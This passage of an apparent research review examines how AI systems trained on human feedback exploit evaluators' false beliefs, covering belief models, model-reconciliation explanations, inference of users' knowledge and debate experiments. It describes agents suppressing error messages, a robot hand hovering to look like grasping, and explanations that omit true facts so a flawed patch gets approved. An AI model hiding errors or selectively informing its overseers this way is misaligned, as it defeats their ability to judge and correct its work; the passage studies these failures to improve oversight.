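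Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't reliably help. With the values above, the agent benefits from hiding errors only if she assigns a hidden failure a probability below 5/6, so a very suspicious evaluator would discourage it. But some programs also print nothing when they install successfully. If the lack of output makes her suspect that the agent skipped the work, the agent learns to print long logs she would rather not read.

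Developers could instead tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases with an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Taking her beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Ignoring her beliefs never led to the best behaviour. In the fourth case, the agent still hid errors, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses error messages. The evaluator's choices revealed only an average value for successful installations with and without suppression, so the algorithm could not learn that she disliked the suppression.

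Real evaluators don't have beliefs this detailed. If twenty statements about a computer can each be true or false at each of ten moments, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible sequences, and nobody assigns a probability to each. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

### From events to features

Lang and Forré build their human belief model on this suggestion. A feature is a property of the system's behaviour that the evaluator cares about, such as whether a robot hand grasps a ball. The model has four parts:

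- Ω is the set of features.
- Λ gives the true strength of each feature in everything the AI system could do.
- E gives the strength that the evaluator believes each feature has in everything she could observe.
- V is the set of rewards that developers consider possible, where a reward R assigns a value to each feature.

Let λ(ξ) be the list of true strengths for a behaviour ξ, and ε(o) the list of believed strengths for an observation o. The value of the behaviour and the evaluator's score for the observation are then

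G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ)(ω) R(ω) and G_O(o) = Σ ε(o)(ω) R(ω),

where both sums run over all features ω in Ω. Both contain the same R, because she applies her real values to what she believes happened. The model thus describes how she is wrong, whereas the assumption that a judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions only limits how often.

A simplified version of the robot-hand case has two features, grasping the ball and hovering in front of it. The evaluator gives grasping a value of 1 and hovering a value of 0. Both look like grasping to her from the front camera, but a side camera shows the gap between the hand and the ball.

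| What the hand does | Camera | True strengths (grasping, hovering) | Believed strengths | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the ball | Front | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Hovers | Front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Hovers | Side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

If developers have only the front camera, naive learning matches the evaluator's scores to what the hand actually did and gives hovering a value of 1. The hand can then earn full reward without touching the ball. A belief model matches both scores to grasping, because she thought she saw grasping both times. It correctly gives grasping a value of 1 and leaves the value of hovering undetermined, since she never believed that the hand was hovering. Once she scores the side view, the model can give hovering its correct value of 0.

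### What the scores leave open

The belief model can be right about everything the evaluator thinks and still leave some of her values unknown. Lang and Forré derive exactly which ones, treating Λ and E as linear functions that turn rewards into values and scores:

1. Let R be the evaluator's true reward, so her scores are E(R).
2. Suppose another reward R′ in V would produce the same scores, so E(R′) = E(R).
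3. Because E is linear, E(R′ − R) = 0. The rewards that E turns into zero form its kernel, written ker E, so the difference R′ − R is in ker E. It is also in V, because V contains all sums and multiples of its members.
4. The values that the two rewards give to the system's behaviour differ by Λ(R′ − R).

Conversely, anyone can add a member of both ker E and V to the true reward without changing a single score. The possible errors in the inferred values are therefore exactly

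Λ(ker E ∩ V),

which they call the ambiguity.

With the front camera alone, ker E contains every reward of the form (0, t), which gives grasping no value and hovering a value of t. Adding such a reward changes the value of a hovering hand by t but leaves the evaluator's scores the same, whatever t is. With both cameras, only the reward (0, 0) makes every score zero, so there is no ambiguity. Lang and Forré call such a model complete.

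A model is complete if the true strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the strengths that the evaluator believes she has seen. This can hold even if she misinterprets some observations. Suppose the side view is blurred, and she reads a hovering hand as half grasping and half hovering, or (0.5, 0.5), and gives it a score of 0.5. If developers know that she reads the view this way, and grasping has a value of 1, they can solve 0.5 × 1 + 0.5h = 0.5 to find that hovering has a value of h = 0.

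Code review can leave the same kind of gap. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Her scores are compatible with a reward that favours vulnerabilities, because she never believed she had seen one. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability she notices removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the earlier one. Similarly, developers could learn how much the shop's programmer minds a rearranged array by showing her a patch that prints the array before and after sorting and asking for her verdict.

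Prior knowledge can also replace an observation. In another example, a child's scores for four stories reveal how much she likes rule-breaking, unusual storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three scores are enough if developers already know that her value for scariness is exactly the opposite of her value for moral lessons. They can make up for the missing score by excluding from V any rewards that don't fit this pattern, but they will infer the wrong values if the pattern doesn't hold for this child.

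If some ambiguity remains, the model may do more harm than naive learning. With only the front camera, an algorithm could assign hovering a value of 5, which would fit all the scores but reward hovering more than the naive value of 1. Lang and colleagues give an example in which a reward that fits the feedback leads to worse behaviour than maximising appearances. They suggest that developers look for algorithms that act cautiously when the feedback does not determine the values.

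### How exact the belief model has to be

Developers will never know an evaluator's beliefs perfectly. Lang and colleagues prove that, in their probability-based version, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity. But their bound on the error in the values can be large when the observations barely distinguish the features.

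In the two-camera example, suppose developers think she reads the blurred side view as (0.5, 0.5), but she actually reads it as (0.55, 0.45). She gives it a score of 0.55, so they infer that hovering is worth 0.1. Now suppose the view is so blurred that they assume (0.9, 0.1) and the truth is (0.95, 0.05). She gives it a score of 0.95, so they infer that hovering is worth 0.5. The same error in the belief model makes the inferred value five times as wrong, because almost everything she sees still looks like grasping. Developers therefore learn more from observations that she interprets very differently from one another than from many that she interprets similarly.

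Whoever models the evaluator may not know which features she uses. Lang and Forré show that a model that uses different features can still work if it covers the true one. A model covers the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, it has a reward that gives the same values to everything the system could do and the same scores to everything the evaluator could observe.

For the robot hand, the covering model could use the features "at the ball" and "holding the ball". Grasping is then (1, 1) and hovering is (1, 0). If the evaluator values grasping at g and hovering at h, the covering model matches these values by assigning h to "at the ball" and g − h to "holding the ball". If the covering model is complete, any reward in it that reproduces her scores also gives the right values, even though the model doesn't describe how she thinks.

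A covering model can be more ambiguous than the true one but never less. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator looks from below, so she can't tell some positions from their mirror images. A model that treats mirror images as unrelated allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image. She considers the two positions equally likely, so these rewards cancel in her scores and the feedback can't rule this reward function out. The ambiguity disappears if V contains only rewards that treat mirror images alike.

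A model with a single feature called "goodness" would also cover every evaluator's values, but developers could fill in the feature's true strength for each behaviour only if they already knew how good that behaviour was. A useful model therefore needs features that are easier to measure than the values themselves.

### Building a belief model from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, to supply the features. Such a model turns its input into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The procedure has four steps:

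1. Give the foundation model a full record of what the AI system did, and treat its activations as the true feature strengths.
2. Use a version of the same model that understands only as much as the evaluator does. Give it what she saw, and treat its activations as her believed feature strengths.
3. Find weights for the second set of activations that reproduce her scores.
4. Apply the same weights to the first set to calculate the value of what the system really did, and train the system on these values.

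Step 2 is the most speculative. If the evaluator merely lacks information, developers can use the same model for both steps and, in step 2, show it only what she saw. In the front camera example, the model would get the hand's true position in step 1 and her video in step 2. If she also misunderstands what she sees, developers could tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator, retrain it to do so, or use a less capable version from earlier in its training.

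Lang and Forré did not test the proposal, which depends on several assumptions. One is that the value of a behaviour is a weighted sum of its features, but features can interact. For example, a patch that rearranges an array may be harmless unless another script reads the array later, so "rearranges the array" and "a script reads it later" have no fixed values of their own. The model would need a combined feature for scripts that read a rearranged array. A foundation model's activations may contain such combined features, but they may not contain one for every interaction that matters.

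They also assume that developers know the exact score the evaluator would give to each observation. In practice, people usually choose between two outputs, which reveals only the differences between scores and leaves a constant unknown. This constant doesn't affect training for suitably balanced models, but the activations of foundation models usually aren't balanced this way, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply.

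The translation between the foundation model's activations and the evaluator's features must also be linear, and the same translation must work for both the true and the believed strengths. Linearity has some support from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler components. They have found many components that people can interpret, and these are linear in the original activations. It is more doubtful that one translation would work for both sets of strengths. An instruction to think like the programmer might make the model output that sort() returns a copy while its activations still represent the fact that it doesn't. Step 3 would then match her approval to a rearranged array, which is the mistake the procedure is meant to prevent. Lang and Forré acknowledge that imitating a person's answers may not change a model's internal representation, though they also cite a model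 trained to predict human behaviour whose activations helped predict people's brain activity.

Using a less capable copy doesn't guarantee that its misunderstandings will match the programmer's either. An early version of a model could correctly identify what sort() does while failing at things the programmer finds easy. Before training anything on the values, developers could check this by comparing the features the copy recognises with the programmer's answers about the same patches.

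### Choosing what to explain

Before the programmer gives a verdict, the agent needs to know which of her beliefs to correct. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a comparison between two models of a task, the AI system's own and its estimate of the human's. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs, requirements and effects. A plan with the lowest total cost in the system's model may look wasteful or wrong in the human's.

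In one example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. The human thinks the robot can just pick up the block and go, so tucking in the arm looks pointless to her. The robot can fix this by telling her one fact, that moving requires a tucked arm.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation in this sense as a change to the human's model that makes the system's best plan the best one there too. To find the smallest such change, Chakraborti and colleagues write both models as sets of simple statements and search as follows:

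1. Start with the human's model and no corrections.
2. Find the cheapest plan in the current model. If the system's plan costs no more, stop and report the corrections made so far.
3. Otherwise, create new models that each contain one more correction, always replacing something in the human's model with what the system's model has instead.
4. Test every model with one correction before any with two, every model with two before any with three, and so on.

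The search tries smaller sets of corrections first, so the first set that works is as small as possible. To save time, it prioritises corrections that concern an action in the system's plan or in the plan the human expected.

Suppose the coding agent changes its patch to copy the array, sort the copy and show the ten largest orders. Each step has a cost of 1. The agent knows that an invoice script reads the array in the evening and needs it in order of arrival. The programmer doesn't know about this script and thinks sort() makes a copy anyway, so the first step looks unnecessary to her. She also has two false beliefs about how the panel displays prices and empty rows.

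| Corrections to her model | Cheapest plan in the corrected model |
|---|---|
| None | Sort, show |
| sort() rearranges its input | Sort, show |
| The invoice script reads the array in the evening | Sort, show |
| Both of these | Copy, sort, show |

The facts about prices and empty rows don't help either, so the search rejects all four single corrections. It then tries pairs until it finds the pair in the last row. It tests at most 11 of the 16 possible models, and the explanation contains two sentences instead of four. If the agent had corrected only her beliefs about the steps in its plan, it would have mentioned sort() and the display but left out the invoice script, and she would still have seen no reason to copy the array.

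How many errors an explanation must correct depends on the task. In tests with toy blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues gave the human's model ten errors, and the smallest explanations corrected only two or three. In a delivery task with five errors, they had to correct four or five. Finding the smallest explanation also becomes much slower as the models differ more, since n differences allow 2ⁿ sets of corrections. On one of the block problems, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten.

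*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses a logic solver instead. When every action has the same cost, the solver checks that the plan reaches the goal. The method then looks for the smallest explanation that also implies that no shorter plan reaches the goal.

An agent can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) describes how a system can accept a slightly worse plan if this shortens the explanation enough. The copying patch, for example, uses a little more memory than sorting the original array, but it can't change the dispatch order. The programmer could therefore approve it safely whether or not she understands sort(), though she may find the extra step odd.

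### When the human's model is uncertain

Chakraborti and colleagues (2017) assume that the system already has an accurate copy of the human's model. They acknowledge that a real system would have to learn this model, and suggest that future work consider several possible models and narrow them down through dialogue.

For the copying patch, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 that the programmer knows what sort() does and 0.5 that she knows about the invoice script. It might get these estimates from knowledge tracing. If the two are independent and its explanations work, the probability that she sees why the copy is necessary is:

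| The agent explains | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 |
| sort() only | 0.50 |
| The invoice script only | 0.60 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Explaining both facts always works, but on average she lacks only 0.9 of the two, so more than half of the explanation tells her something she already knows. This hardly matters when the explanation is two short sentences, but with twenty possible corrections, the agent may do better to test her knowledge first.

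An uncertain model also makes it harder to say which explanation is smallest. One sentence that works for 60% of programmers is shorter than two that work for all of them, but which is better depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do.

### What people choose to explain

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people naturally explain plans by correcting someone else's model. Participants played a search-and-rescue robot in a damaged building. For each of 12 plans, they saw the robot's route on an accurate map and marked corrections on a teammate's outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was the best one.

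The 12 participants who received no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as they could, and most of their explanations matched the smallest sets of corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the maps had few differences and there was no time limit, which may be why the first group marked everything. People therefore seem able to select the corrections that matter, but mainly when they have a reason to be brief.

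Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were enough, and many added written comments. Similarly, the programmer might accept that the invoice script reads the array and still want to know how the agent found this out. The task measured what people choose to say, not whether a listener would understand it, and with only 22 participants, it gives only a rough idea of what people prefer.

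### Can the smallest correction mislead?

The search stops once the system's plan looks right to the human, even if her model still contains false beliefs. This is often sensible. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

But a small explanation may stop working when the human learns more. If she knows only that Fetch must tuck in its arm, she may later discover that it must also lower its torso. She doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so she will expect a separate step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a monotonic explanation as one that keeps working whatever other corrections she receives. For Fetch, the smallest such explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the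 arm lowers the torso.

The difference matters more when the system is wrong. Suppose the agent proposes the original patch, which sorts the array directly and runs after dispatch, but this time doesn't know about the invoice script. The programmer knows about the script but thinks sort() makes a copy. The patch is fine in the agent's model because nothing reads the array later, and in hers because the array stays intact. Since the patch is already the best plan in both models, the smallest explanation is empty. She approves the patch, and the evening's invoices come out in the wrong order.

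One true sentence about sort() would have shown her that the invoice script was about to read a rearranged array, and she would have objected. But the search selects corrections that make the agent's plan look right to her, and this one makes it look worse. An agent that explained itself this way could keep her from finding the problem without lying or even knowing about it.

A monotonic explanation would help here. The smallest one is the agent's claim that no script reads the array after the panel has run. Saying nothing would be smaller, but it stops working as soon as she learns what sort() does. The agent's claim is false, but she knows that and can say so. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this kind of reply, in which the human corrects the system's model instead of her own. In their tests with toy blocks, monotonic explanations contained three to five corrections instead of two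 or three, and took between 5 and 18 minutes to find.

If a system may also use statements it knows are false, it can make almost any plan look right. Chakraborti and colleagues exclude such explanations by allowing only corrections that agree with the system's own model, but note that dropping this requirement would let the system deceive people. The requirement prevents lies, but the system could still stay silent about sort(), so it also needs a rule about which true facts it must mention.

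Human belief models have a related weakness, because Λ should contain the true strength of every feature. If a foundation model supplies these strengths but has no information about the invoice script, the calculated value of the patch will be wrong, however well the programmer's beliefs are represented. Lang and Forré leave to future work the case in which the evaluator has information that the learned reward lacks. Until someone solves it, developers can treat an unexpected verdict as possible evidence about the task before they attribute it to the evaluator's false beliefs. If the programmer rejects a patch that the agent considers safe, she may have misunderstood sort(), or she may know about a script that the agent has never seen.

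## How accurately do AI systems infer what a person knows?

Belief models and model reconciliation both need an estimate of what the programmer believes. The coding agent could guess from her messages whether she is experienced, or whether she knows that sort() rearranges its input. It could also notice from one of her replies that it had guessed wrong.

Oversight depends mainly on whether an AI system can judge which particular premises the evaluator knows and notice when it has guessed wrong. If 80% of proficient JavaScript programmers know what sort() does to its input, a system that recognises every proficient programmer and assumes they all know this will still be wrong about one in five of them. The most encouraging results so far concern people's general level of expertise, and there is very little evidence on whether AI systems notice their own wrong guesses.

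### How well people judge each other's knowledge

People tend to overestimate how many others know something that they know themselves, a bias called the curse of knowledge. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* summarises an experiment that used a list of facts that about half of people knew. Participants marked the facts they knew, then estimated what percentage of other people knew each one. Their estimates were too high for the facts they knew. For example, someone who knew that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might say that 80% of people know this, when only 50% do.

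People also misremember what they used to think. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which participants estimated the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's visit to the USSR, including an agreement on a joint space programme. Once they knew the outcomes, their memories of their estimates shifted towards what had happened. A specialist who once thought sort() made a copy may likewise forget how natural the mistake seemed.

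People's estimates of what others know are still informative. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* reports that Fussell and Krauss found an average correlation of 0.67 between these estimates and what others actually knew. This is consistent with the curse of knowledge, because someone who overestimates the share of people who know each fact by 20 points can still rank the facts correctly. The same paper tested a heuristic that used web searches to estimate how widely known a fact was. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of participants who marked each statement as true, though this was a different type of correlation. Some participants were probably guessing, since 27.3% marked the false statement that Ernest Hemingway was British as true.

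Even a perfect estimate of what a group knows may be little help in predicting what one member knows. If exactly half of all programmers know what sort() does to its input, and the agent has no other evidence about a particular programmer, it can do no better than chance at guessing whether that programmer knows.

Language models may have a similar problem because they know so much. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports an analysis of reading times in which proper names such as Tupelo, Elvis Presley's birthplace, were much more predictable to language models than to human readers. The difference was greater for larger models. This evidence is preliminary, and it concerns which words a model expects, not how it would answer a question about what a reader knows. But it is a reason to doubt that more capable models will automatically be better at recognising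 what people don't know.

### Guessing a general level

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to infer people's expertise from how they worded and typed their questions. Forty participants, mostly university students, asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, they rated their own expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. GPT-4.1 then estimated these ratings, using ten other questions and ratings from the same person as examples. Its average error was 0.398 points, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method tested.

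That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. Participants rated themselves as novices on 651 of the questions, so always answering "novice" would have given an average error of about 0.95, lower than any earlier method's. An error of 0.398 is still much lower, but the ten examples probably helped a lot, because someone who has repeatedly called herself a novice in chemistry is likely to do so again. The error was higher when the examples came from other people, as they would for an agent meeting a new evaluator.

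Adding typing behaviour to wording improved the estimates only a little. The error was 0.488 with wording alone and 0.790 with typing alone. In one case where typing helped, a self-described expert asked the chatbot to tell her everything about two scheduling methods. The model rated her as a novice from her wording alone, but including her fluent typing corrected the estimate.

Since the participants rated themselves, the system learned to predict how much they thought they knew. A programmer who wrongly feels sure that sort() makes a copy may rate herself highly, and a system that predicted her rating perfectly would reproduce her overconfidence.

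Even if an AI system knows someone's level, it may not be able to write for that level. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-WHY*, which contains 13,392 "why" questions. For 400 of them, GPT-4 wrote explanations for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Three people judged the level of each explanation without knowing which readers it was for. Their majority verdict matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. For 40 questions, the researchers also selected explanations from suitable websites, and these matched 79% of the time. Most of GPT-4's explanations seemed to be at high school level, regardless of the level requested.

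The human studies used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so they are a poor guide to current systems. Joshi and colleagues tested three other model families with automatic measures only. Those models wrote longer explanations for more educated readers, but the readability scores often overlapped between education levels. Nobody appears to have repeated the human studies with a current model.

In a follow-up by Park and colleagues, sixteen of the original participants rated answers from a newer model, GPT-5.3, to 522 of their own questions. The average rating was 3.59 out of 5 when the model had no information about their expertise, 4.01 when it had their self-reported level, and 3.98 when it had the inferred level. Participants therefore liked the answers better when the model had either level, and the inferred one worked about as well as the self-reported one. But these ratings don't measure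 whether anyone understood the answers better.

### Guessing knowledge of a particular fact

In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) came closer to testing knowledge of individual premises. They gave seven language models a company's Slack messages from 2017 to 2024. The models picked out technical terms and classified each as known, possibly known or unknown to a particular person. Twenty-seven people then rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

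| Model | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 |
| o3 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 |

If people's ratings were spread evenly across the scale, always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, so several of these models may have done no better than a fixed guess. Errors tended to be large for people with very few messages, but people with thousands of messages were not consistently easier to judge than people with moderate numbers. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages were greetings, brief acknowledgements or arrangements, which reveal little about expertise.

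The task also left out the beliefs that are hardest to detect. The terms came from the messages, so the task would miss a programmer's assumption that sort() makes a copy if she never mentioned it. She could rate her knowledge of JavaScript at 90 and still be wrong about this function. The researchers also told the models to choose "unknown" when they had too little evidence, so this category combined terms a person didn't know with terms the person had revealed too little about.

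An error of about 21 points is less serious if the agent then tests the person's knowledge of the premise. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, two right answers raised the estimate from 0.60 to 0.95. They would raise a starting estimate of 0.39 to 0.89, shrinking the gap from 21 points to 6. This comparison is rough because a familiarity rating isn't a probability, but it suggests that a mediocre first guess can be good enough for an agent that asks questions.

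*KNOWLEDGEGAIN* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026) measured knowledge with test questions instead of self-ratings. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered six questions about each of 30 scientific findings. They then read a news article, a research abstract or a social media post about the finding, and answered the same questions again without looking back at it. They could always answer "I do not know". People who read abstracts improved from 21% to 75% correct. After reading, people scored 80% with news articles and 49% with posts.

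The researchers then tried to make a language model imitate these readers. They added one feature at a time:

1. At first, the model simply answered the questions. It got far too many right and never said it didn't know.
2. They gave it descriptions of different types of reader. This barely helped.
3. They made it answer from a short summary of what a reader might remember, without access to the full text. It became less accurate, and so somewhat more like a human reader.
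4. They let it answer "I do not know", which made its answers much more realistic.
5. They had it give a probability for each possible answer and then drew one answer at random according to those probabilities. This produced the closest match overall.

The mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical), fell from 4.95 to 0.02 for the answers as a whole, but only from 5.10 to 1.93 for individual questions. The model's pre-reading answers still showed too much knowledge, and its predictions of how much people would learn had a correlation of only 0.26 with what they actually learned.

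The model therefore imitated how often readers made mistakes much better than it predicted which mistakes they made. If developers used a simulated programmer to decide which premises to explain, the simulated programmer might have a realistic number of gaps in its knowledge, but in the wrong places. The reader descriptions also had little effect, which is a reason not to rely on Lang and Forré's simplest suggestion, telling a model to think like a typical evaluator.

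### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Soós and colleagues used the simulated reader to select training examples for a small model that writes science news. People preferred its articles to those of the strongest automated alternative in 87% of comparisons, but other tests found a much smaller difference in what people learned. Accuracy after reading was 88.1% for the new model's articles and 85.5% for the alternative's. Accuracy rose by 45.7 percentage points after reading the new model's articles and 44.6 points after reading the alternative's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

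The researchers' main measure adjusts for what readers already knew:

g = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

If someone improves from 40% to 85%, for example, g is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so she has learned three quarters of what she was missing. The average g was 0.777 for the new model's articles and 0.719 for the alternative's, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Selecting examples with the simulator may therefore have helped people learn, but it had a much clearer effect on what they preferred to read.

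The study by Fichtel and colleagues showed a similar gap in conversations. Participants found the model instructed to check their understanding more responsive, but they learned no more from it than from the other model. Their average ratings of their own understanding also rose by about the same amount with both, from 2.5 to 3.8 with the instructed model and from 2.4 to 3.7 with the other.

A programmer may praise an agent's summary because it is easy to read and fits what she already believes about sort(), so the agent can't tell from her praise whether it judged her knowledge correctly.

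### Noticing a wrong guess

An AI system can notice that it has misjudged what someone knows only if it looks for evidence of understanding and interprets that evidence correctly. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) proposed studying this through grounding acts, such as clarifying or acknowledging what someone has said. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted these acts in logs of conversations with OpenAI models. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users asked follow-up questions 15.6 times as often as the models did.

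These ratios compare assistants with the people they were helping, who had a different role in the conversation. In another dataset, where people played the assistant, they also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The difference in follow-up questions is more informative, because users there asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. However, the datasets involved somewhat different tasks, and the models are now old.

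Misunderstandings also tended to persist. A user's turn had a 12% chance of correcting, repeating or restarting a request at the start of a conversation, but a 30% chance after another such turn. The increase may be partly because some requests are harder, but it also suggests that the models often failed to recover after a user pointed out a problem.

People often misunderstand something without saying so. In the study by Fichtel and colleagues, participants rarely said that they didn't understand. Asking a programmer to explain the patch in her own words might reveal more than waiting for her to object. Participants in that study who explained more to the instructed model tended to score higher on the comprehension test, but the correlation was weak (0.16), and people who already understood may have had more to say.

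An agent can also misinterpret silence. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents distinguish proposals that users accepted from proposals they ignored. In one example, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user either agrees or moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if she agreed and ask her if she didn't answer. An agent gets credit only if it handles both cases correctly.

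Given the full conversation history, four small models from recent families succeeded in 3% to 14% of these pairs. With specialised memory software, the best result was 23%. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between acting and asking would get both right in 25% of pairs. But acting without permission explains only part of these low scores. One version of Qwen carried out only 26% of the ignored proposals but still succeeded in just 13% of pairs, so it must often have failed to act on accepted proposals or to ask about ignored ones.

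When this agent was given the text of the assistant's proposals but not told whether the user had accepted them, it carried out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26% without the text. In a separate comparison, adding whether the user had accepted each proposal raised Qwen's success rate from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek's from 7% to 41%, while Gemini's stayed near zero. A model of the evaluator should therefore record how the agent learned each item and whether the evaluator confirmed it. Otherwise, if the agent suggests moving the invoice script to the morning and the programmer changes the subject, the agent may later treat the conflict with the panel as resolved. Some models may act badly even on an accurate record.

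Few benchmarks test whether a model keeps track of who knows what, a part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and knowledge to others. Chen and colleagues classified 34 benchmarks related to memory and grounding and found that only two test whether a model can work out what an absent participant missed. That skill would help an agent remember that the programmer wasn't present when a colleague mentioned the invoice script. It wouldn't help much with her belief about sort(), because she formed it before the conversation began and no transcript records it.

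## Does debate correct a judge who starts with a false belief?

A debate might correct the programmer's false belief about sort() even if the agent has never detected it. A debater arguing against the patch can gain by pointing out that sort() rearranges the array, even without knowing what she believes. Several experiments help show how often this works.

### People who started out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They first asked each participant a general question, for example whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. They then asked which of two statements on a narrower point was right. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the United States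 funded exploratory research and lost interest when such flights seemed unviable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second statement, which is false.

She then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. Other participants had a consultancy with a single copy instead.

| Protocol | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
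|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Consultancy changed more people's answers but did not improve accuracy, since 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. It also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, while debate raised it from 58 to 68.

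The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. By a simple calculation, chance could also explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. The 19 to 4 split among people who changed their minds is better evidence for debate.

Judges with a false general belief improved the most, but their accuracy after the debate was still below chance, and the improvement is not significant after adjustment (p = 0.163). The improvement also seems to reflect how many of them were wrong to begin with. Of the 36 who first chose the false statement, 13 (36%) corrected themselves. Among judges with a true general belief, 6 of the 18 who first chose wrongly (33%) did so. These groups are small, but the results suggest that a debate corrects about a third of wrong answers, whether or not the judge holds a false general belief.

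Carro and colleagues recorded the judges' beliefs but did not tell the debaters about them, so the experiment measures what debate does without an evaluator model. However, its rules partly substituted for one by requiring each debater to argue from the general claim behind its statement. The debater defending the flight ban therefore had to maintain that supersonic aircraft exist, and in a printed example it began with Concorde's commercial service. This directly challenged the belief of any judge who doubted that such aircraft existed.

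An ordinary debate about the patch would have no such rule, so the results may overstate how well debaters would do when they have to guess which premise the judge is missing.

### Does the correction carry over?

Correcting the programmer's belief about sort() is more useful if she also recognises the problem in the next patch. To test whether corrections carry over in this way, Carro and colleagues had another 89 people answer a question, read a debate about it, and then answer a different question on the same topic. After the debate about the flight ban, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. 50.6% answered the first question correctly before the debate, and 58.4% answered the second correctly after it.

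Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to carry over to related questions, because the 58.4% accuracy on those questions is close to the 57.6% in the group that answered the same question twice. But a test of whether the judges did better than the 50% expected from guessing gave p = 1.0. The p-value is so high partly because the adjustment for multiple tests raises it, up to a maximum of 1. Without the adjustment, a simple test on 52 right answers out of 89 gives about 0.14. The result is too weak to rule out guessing, but it doesn't show that the debate taught people nothing about related questions.

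The similarity between the two groups is weak evidence too. According to the confidence interval, accuracy on the debated question could be anywhere from 15 points lower to 13 points higher than on the related question. That range includes both full transfer and no transfer. The participants also answered the related question only once, so nobody knows how many would have been right about it before the debate. Asking both questions before and after the debate would give a much clearer answer.

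### Beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with stronger opinions. Half of its 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. They judged whether claims about the disease were true, with the help of either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had relevant sources to cite, and the judges could ask the models questions.

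Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancy sessions. Debate improved accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The paper's abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these are differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The first is large partly because mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. The second is not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

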